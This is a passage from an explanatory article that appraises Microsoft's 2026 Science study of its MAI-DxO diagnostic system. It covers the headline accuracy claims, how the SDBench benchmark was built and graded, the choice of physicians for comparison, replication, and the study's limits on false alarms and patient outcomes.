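Microsoft's study of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which the journal Science published on 22 October 2026, is a good case to try them on. The system starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint (a paper posted before peer review), described an earlier version in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. For example, one doctor ranks the possible diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis and a third objects to expensive tests.

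On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Microsoft's researchers wrote the paper, so the outside endorsement comes mainly from Science, which published it.

### 1. The claim and the version

News outlets drew different claims from the same study. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) called the system more than twice as accurate as general physicians, while ummid.com ran the headline *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). Both figures come from the hard cases, where the system scored 2.3 times as high as doctors with reference materials and 3.8 times as high as doctors without them, who scored 22%. The ratio was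 only 1.7 on the emergency cases.

"Four times" was also the headline claim a year earlier, as in Mikhail (2025), *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*. That claim was about a version built on OpenAI's o3 model, so someone who searches for the study today can easily end up reading about an older system.

The main results in Science used GPT-5, also from OpenAI. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with a simple prompt and without Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, according to the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026) in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. Adding MAI-DxO raised the score by about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost per case by roughly $3,000, from about $8,400. On the emergency cases, it made little difference to accuracy or cost. Most of the lead over doctors therefore came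 from OpenAI's model.

MAI-DxO raised GPT-5.5's score on hard cases from 72% to almost 87%. GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5 when each worked alone, so a hospital can't assume that a system will score as well after the next update.

Microsoft announced the study under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Sizov reports that Microsoft defines medical superintelligence as surpassing the strongest human-led health systems. The study compared MAI-DxO with generalists working alone, so it didn't test whether MAI-DxO meets that definition.

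### 2. What the endorser did

A journal's reviewers read the manuscript and advise the editors. They can judge whether the comparison is fair, whether the statistics suit the data and whether the conclusions follow, and they can ask for more experiments. They don't normally rerun the study, so they have to trust the researchers about details like how they recruited the doctors. Some journals, including *Nature*, publish reviewers' reports alongside the paper. *Science* traditionally has not, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn what its reviewers questioned.

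Comparing the preprint with the published study is a partial substitute. In 2025, Microsoft tested the system only on the NEJM cases and told the doctors not to use search engines or other online sources. Nori and colleagues explained that the doctors might otherwise have found the published answers. Outside critics, including Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy in *AI vs doctors* (2025), objected that such artificial conditions left out the complexity of real practice.

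The published study added the emergency cases and a comparison in which doctors could consult references. These changes made the comparison fairer and reduced Microsoft's lead, but outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers, the critics or Microsoft's own researchers prompted them.

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston plans to test MAI-DxO with Microsoft, and the Mayo Clinic is helping Microsoft train a different medical model. Neither project involves vouching for the results in Science, though readers who see these famous hospitals named in the news coverage might think otherwise.

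### 3. Who pays

This check is unusually easy for *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues. The benchmark's web page lists all 15 authors under Microsoft, so readers know from the start that the developer ran the study and can allow for it.

A study by university doctors would take more work to check. A reader could start with the competing-interests statement and then look up the American physicians in Open Payments. But many authors don't declare their ties, as the social media research showed. A software company that sells no covered medical product also may not have to report its payments to doctors.

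### 4. Who designed the test and held the answers

Microsoft designed the benchmark, SDBench, but took the correct diagnoses for the hard cases from NEJM's published accounts of the patients. For the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues used 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025, so they couldn't drop the ones the system got wrong. They also hid the newest 56 from the development team until the methods were final, and the system did about as well on those as on the others.

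Hiding the newest cases also helped guard against memorised answers, because most of those cases appeared after the models had finished training. Newer models may have seen more of the cases, but memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. GPT-5.5 probably had more chance than GPT-5 to learn the published answers, yet it scored lower on its own.

The emergency cases come from *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), a database released to researchers that covers about 425,000 emergency stays at Beth Israel between 2011 and 2019. Microsoft used only 325 of these stays, so the selection rules matter much more than they would for consecutive cases.

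Two other AI models helped run the evaluation. One, the gatekeeper, had the full case file and revealed a finding only when the doctor or the system requested it. If either ordered a test that wasn't in the file, the gatekeeper made up a realistic result. The other model, the judge, compared each final diagnosis with the published one, using rules that physicians had written.

A fault in the gatekeeper or judge model could have favoured either MAI-DxO or the doctors. In the 2025 study, physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but decided that none had given away the diagnosis. Microsoft's in-house physicians also regraded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from doctors. They disagreed with the judge on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. These error rates are low, but grading by physicians from outside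 the company would have been more convincing.

The choice of doctors probably helped MAI-DxO more. The 2025 study had 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Outside the study, they might have referred many of these patients to specialists. They averaged just under 12 minutes per case, and the best got 41% right. They could have taken longer, but no patient's health depended on their answers.

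Trial registries are little help in checking a benchmark study. Researchers usually register trials that involve patients, not benchmark tests, so an outsider has no dated plan to compare with the published paper.

### 5. Whether the answer could have been no

A system can do badly on SDBench. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46% on the hard cases by itself. But Microsoft decided whether to submit its results, and a top journal would probably have been less interested in a system that did worse than doctors.

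Microsoft did publish some results that don't flatter MAI-DxO, such as its negligible benefit on the emergency cases. If the researchers had wanted only to promote the system, they could have left out the comparison with GPT-5 on its own.

Science's rejections are harder to check. The journal turns down most of the papers it receives, but rejections are private, and editors often reject sound work because it isn't new or important enough. Retractions and published criticisms show some of the mistakes that got through. An individual expert's record is easier to check, because a reader can search for their earlier evaluations. For the favourable study of Epic's second sepsis model, that search would have shown that two of its authors had criticised the first model.

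### 6. How many were asked

If a company quotes a physician who praises its product, the reader should want to know how many other physicians it approached. Public records seldom show this. An advisory council's page, for instance, names the people who joined but not those who declined.

When the developer ran the study, an outsider can check how many versions it tried, since the best of many scores is partly due to luck. Nori and colleagues described five configurations of MAI-DxO in 2025. The headline score of 85.5% came from the most elaborate, which ran several panels of simulated doctors and had another panel choose the final diagnosis. The standard configuration scored 81.9%, so reporting the best one added only 3.6 points.

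o3 alone scored 78.6%, and the standard version's lead over it was too small to rule out chance. But every configuration with no spending limit on tests beat the doctors by at least 60 points.

### 7. Whether anyone has repeated it

No outside team appears to have published a repeat of the MAI-DxO study by early December 2026, but the study had been out for only six weeks. Microsoft has made a partial repeat possible. The benchmark's code is public, and researchers can get the emergency cases after completing training and signing a data agreement, but they need a licence from NEJM for the hard cases. Five invented cases are open to everyone, but these are for trying out the software, not for measuring how well a system diagnoses.

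The benchmark page links to the code for a simple baseline agent, but not for Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO. Outsiders can therefore check whether GPT-5 alone scores about 79%, a score that accounts for most of the lead over doctors. To check what MAI-DxO adds, they would need to get its code or rebuild it from the description.

Studies of similar systems also help, though they aren't replications. In April 2026, Science published a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel tested an OpenAI reasoning model on cases that included real emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). This makes it more plausible that a system built on OpenAI's newer models could beat generalists.

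The same month, Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues reported in JAMA Network Open that language models were very accurate at final diagnoses but worse at differential diagnosis, listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms (summarised in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026). SDBench's accuracy score counts only the final diagnosis, so a system could score well despite this weakness. A doctor who uses AI early in a case may care more about the list, because a disease that isn't on it may go untested.

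### What the MAI-DxO study supports

The study is good evidence that MAI-DxO, running on GPT-5, can diagnose simulated cases more accurately than generalists working alone. Microsoft ran the study, which is a reason to look for errors but doesn't make the result wrong. An outsider can also work out how large an error would have to be to erase the system's lead. If the judge had wrongly accepted one in ten of the system's "correct" diagnoses on the hard cases and made no such mistakes for the doctors, the system's score would fall from 83% to 75%, still twice the doctors' 36%. The lead would disappear only if the judge had wrongly accepted more than half of those diagnoses, and the 2025 checks found nothing close to that.

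The study can't show how the system compares with specialists or hospital teams, who would normally handle the hardest cases. It also tells us little about false alarms. The 2025 paper states that none of the NEJM patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, and the emergency patients in the new study were all ill enough that doctors admitted them to hospital.

False alarms could matter a lot in ordinary practice. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about a headache and ten of them have a dangerous condition. A system that catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the others would send about 50 people for scans they didn't need. It could still score 90% on a benchmark that included only the ten, because that benchmark wouldn't count false alarms.

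The study also does not show that patients would do better. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* quotes the researchers' caution that they obtained the findings "in a controlled benchmark setting". The study involved no treatment, and the savings are hypothetical because they come from estimated prices for tests that nobody carried out. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes the same point about outcomes and costs.

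The planned study at Beth Israel should fill some of these gaps. Patients who consent will talk to MAI-DxO while receiving their usual care, and the researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. Sizov reports that Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health AI work, expects the study to be the largest of its kind. If it includes people who turn out to have nothing seriously wrong, it could measure false alarms as well as correct diagnoses.

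But if the doctors treat patients without seeing the system's advice, the study can't show whether that advice improves anyone's health. Testing that would take a trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without the system, much as the Swedish breast-screening trial assigned women to screening with or without AI. Microsoft and Beth Israel could make either kind of study easier to check by registering the study and its main outcome before the first patient takes part.
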